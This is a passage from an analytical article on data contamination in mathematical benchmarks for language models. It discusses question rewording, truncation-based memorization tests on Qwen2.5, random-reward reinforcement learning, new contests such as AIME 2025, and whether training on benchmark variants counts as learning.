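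Only one of the five benchmarks, GSM8K, is mathematical, and its problems are at grade-school level. The others test school science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about invented people and places. Several of the updates alter multiple-choice options, which GSM8K doesn't have, so only 12 of the 20 applied to it. These are some of the results on GSM8K, averaged over the 10 models:

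| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.985 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Typing errors | 0.869 | 0.743 | 0.729 |
| Synonyms | 0.864 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Added context, new syntax and synonyms (ITD) | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.750 |

Light edits, such as replacing a few words with synonyms, have high fidelity but low resistance because they barely change the question for either a clean or a contaminated model. The contaminated model can still recall the original answer, which remains correct. Heavier edits interfere with recall but also change which questions a clean model can solve. Even the best update on GSM8K raised resistance by only 0.034 under intensive contamination, or about three questions in a hundred. Some updates did significantly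 better on other benchmarks, but none did so on all five.

In four of the 20 updates, a language model wrote new questions on the same topics. These updates resisted contamination well, scoring 0.89 to 0.98, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. Sun and colleagues tested them only on the science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

None of the 20 changed the numbers in a problem and calculated the new answer. This is a large gap for mathematics, because changing the constants can avoid the conflict between the two properties. For example, replacing x + y = 10 with x + y = 14 leaves the difficulty about the same but makes the memorized answer wrong.

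The fine-tuning experiment on Putnam-AXIOM gives a rough idea of how variants with some new constants would score. The model solved 12 variants before the leak and 33 after it, so between 21 and 45 results changed, and resistance was between 0.55 and 0.79. On the originals, at least 57 results changed, so resistance was at most 0.43. The variants helped more than any rewording did on GSM8K, although the models, problems and training all differ.

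A weakness of the resistance measure is that it counts every changed result, whatever the reason. Training on GSM8K problems may make a small model better at grade-school arithmetic in general, or worse at some questions it used to get right. The resistance scores on GSM8K all lie between 0.73 and 0.77. This could mean that memorization carries over to every kind of rewording, but it could also mean that much of the change has little to do with memorization. Training the same models on different grade-school problems would show how many results change anyway.

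### Questions finished from memory

Leaks also happen without an experimenter causing them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for them in Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models that many researchers use for mathematics experiments. They gave the model the first part of each question, then checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly and whether its reply contained the correct answer.

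One MATH problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, both models scored zero. Some endings are easy to guess, such as a request to give the answer as a fraction, but both models were given the same MATH-500 questions, so easy endings probably don't explain the gap between them.

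The comparison of answers is less fair. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly and Llama only 2.4%, but Llama also solved only 1.6% of the complete questions in this set-up. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama is a better baseline. It solved 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so a correct answer to a truncated question isn't proof of contamination by itself.

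The AIME results are easier to interpret, because a guess among a thousand possible answers rarely succeeds. Wu and colleagues took 16 replies per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Part of the question shown | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| First 80% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| First 60% | 14.6% | 0.8% |
| First 40% | 14.2% | 0.0% |

With the last 60% of each question removed, the model kept about three-quarters of its score on the 2024 exam but scored zero on the 2025 exam, which took place after the model's release. Its 14.2% on the truncated 2024 questions amounts to only about four problems' worth of correct replies, but it is hard to explain unless the model had seen that exam. This doesn't show that the model had memorized the answers, since it may have recalled the questions and then solved them.

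A low completion rate doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. In the newer Qwen3 family, the base version of the 14-billion-parameter model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing 60% of the text, while the version tuned for conversation completed 7.4%. The tuning presumably taught the model to respond to questions instead of continuing them, without removing what the base model had memorized.

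Wu and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning with *random* rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely changed or lowered Llama's. Much of the improvement was due to the prompt format. Before training, Qwen scored 50.6% with the official chat template and 72.2% without it, and training mostly closed that gap.

For the rest, they propose that random rewards bring out memorized answers. The training method limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In their example, the new probability must stay between 80% and 120% of the old one. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit takes effect. Even random rewards then tend to make likely tokens more likely, and for a memorized problem the likely tokens are the memorized answer. But a model can also be confident about a problem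 because it knows how to solve it, so this mechanism doesn't require contamination.

To separate the two explanations, they needed problems that no model could have seen, so they wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers up to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps of arithmetic. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards ruined its performance.

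This supports contamination as the cause, but being new was not the only way the test differed from MATH-500. It consisted of pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, and it needed a different reward that gave partial credit for near misses. MATH problems with new constants would have been a closer comparison. The same model's large drop on Yao and colleagues' AMC variants also suggests contamination, as does the truncation test.

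### New contests

The simplest way to get unseen problems is to wait for the next contest. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they say has a training cutoff of July 2024. It solved 58.5% of 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. The 95% interval for the 21.8-point difference is wide, from about 3 to 40 points, because there are so few new problems.

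Memory could explain the difference, and so could a harder exam. Oladri and colleagues favour difficulty, because of how often the model finished its working within 10,000 tokens:

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |

When the model finished its reply, it was at least as accurate on the new problems as on the old ones, so they conclude that it ran out of room more often and didn't reason worse. This is consistent with a harder exam, but memory could also explain it, because a model that remembers a problem needs less working and so may finish more of its replies to the old problems. DeepSeek also made this model by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could answer some AIME 2024 questions when given less than half of the text.

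Oladri and colleagues also suggest that the 6.6% rate of correct answers in unfinished replies to old problems reflects partly memorized answers, since the rate was zero for the 2025 exam. But 6.6% is only about five problems. If the true rate were the same for the 2025 exam, there would still be about a 27% chance that none of its 19 unfinished replies contained a correct answer.

Altering both sets of problems and comparing the drops in score, as described in the section on measurement, would account for the difference in difficulty between them. A new contest and a set of variants are therefore more useful together than separately.

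A new contest problem may also closely resemble one already on the web. In February 2025 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported finding close matches for several problems of the new AIME on question-and-answer sites. Such overlap is hard to avoid, especially among the easier problems. The first problem that year asked for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97, with both numbers written in base b. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. Many exercises ask when one such expression divides another, and the same subtraction solves them. A model trained before the exam may still have seen similar problems, so its score can partly reflect memory.

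Published research is another source of new problems, and it supplies more than the AIME's 30 a year. *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn theorems from about 400 recent papers into 891 templates, each with a Python script that picks values and calculates the answer. Questions that too closely resembled an item in a public benchmark were discarded. Experts independently worked through 100 of the questions and agreed with 98% of the answers. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had the highest score, 49.4%.

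This changes the solution method as well as the numbers, which a program that generates variants of an old contest problem cannot do. The protection is temporary because Ma and colleagues made the templates and scripts public, and the next models will train on the papers that contain the theorems. In one printed example, the answer for n = 181 is 2^180 · 180!. A model that has learned the formula from the script can substitute any other value of n, so changing n does not test whether it can derive the answer.

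### Training on variants

Developers now generate variants for training as routinely as researchers generate them for testing. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to write new problems that need the same skills as 1,005 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The instructions ruled out changing only the numbers, but allowed changes such as asking for a different quantity, swapping what the problem gives with what it asks for, or moving a problem into a setting where the same idea works differently. For example, finding the number of zeros at the end of 100! is a standard exercise in base 10, where counting factors of 5 is enough, but in base 12 the solver has to count factors of both 2 and 3.

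Benchmark designers also use several of these edits. *REVERSEMATH* reverses problems, and some of the simple perturbations in MATH-Perturb ask for a related quantity.

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the new problems and tested it on AIME 2025 and 2026, both later than the model:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 1,005 old problems | 11.5% |
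| The same, with 5,000 ordinary synthetic problems added | about 12% |
| 6,000 of the more varied problems | 14.5% |
| The same number, chosen over 20 rounds to suit the model's current level | 16.5% |

The 16.5% is still low, but the gain of about 11 points is on new exams, not on variants of the training problems. The model evidently learned something that carries over, so it makes little sense to call the gain contamination.

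The case is less clear when the test itself consists of variants. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of questions from a functional benchmark's programs, and an evaluator then runs the same programs with a new seed. No test question has leaked, but the model has been trained on every template and has learned that the largest product is S²/4. Wu and colleagues did something like this openly with RandomCalculation, training on 700 expressions of a given length and checking progress on another 300 from the same program. The improvement was real, and they treated it as learning. It would be misleading only if taken as evidence that the model had become better at mathematics in general.

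Practice on a benchmark's templates builds real skill, but it raises the score more than it raises ability in the much larger field that the benchmark samples. One argument for counting such gains as learning is that human contestants also practise on old exams, and nobody calls their scores contaminated. The cases differ because contestants don't know which templates will come up, so they have to cover the whole subject.

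This suggests measuring general improvement and familiarity with the templates separately. If training raises a model's score by 30 points on new snapshots and by 10 points on equally difficult problems from elsewhere, about 10 points of the gain come from general improvement and the other 20 from familiarity with the templates. The effect of such training can be narrow. MetaMath-13B, which was trained on rewritten MATH problems, still lost most of its score when Huang and colleagues altered the originals.

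Training on a benchmark's templates also makes the drop in accuracy from original to variant problems less informative. A model that has learned the formula S²/4 for the largest product of two numbers with sum S will maximize xy equally well for x + y = 10 and x + y = 14, so its accuracy won't drop even if it can't explain why equal numbers give the largest product. For models trained on many generated variants, a small drop under new constants is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Replacing xy with x^y would still test whether the model misapplies the formula, at least until that edit also becomes common in training data.
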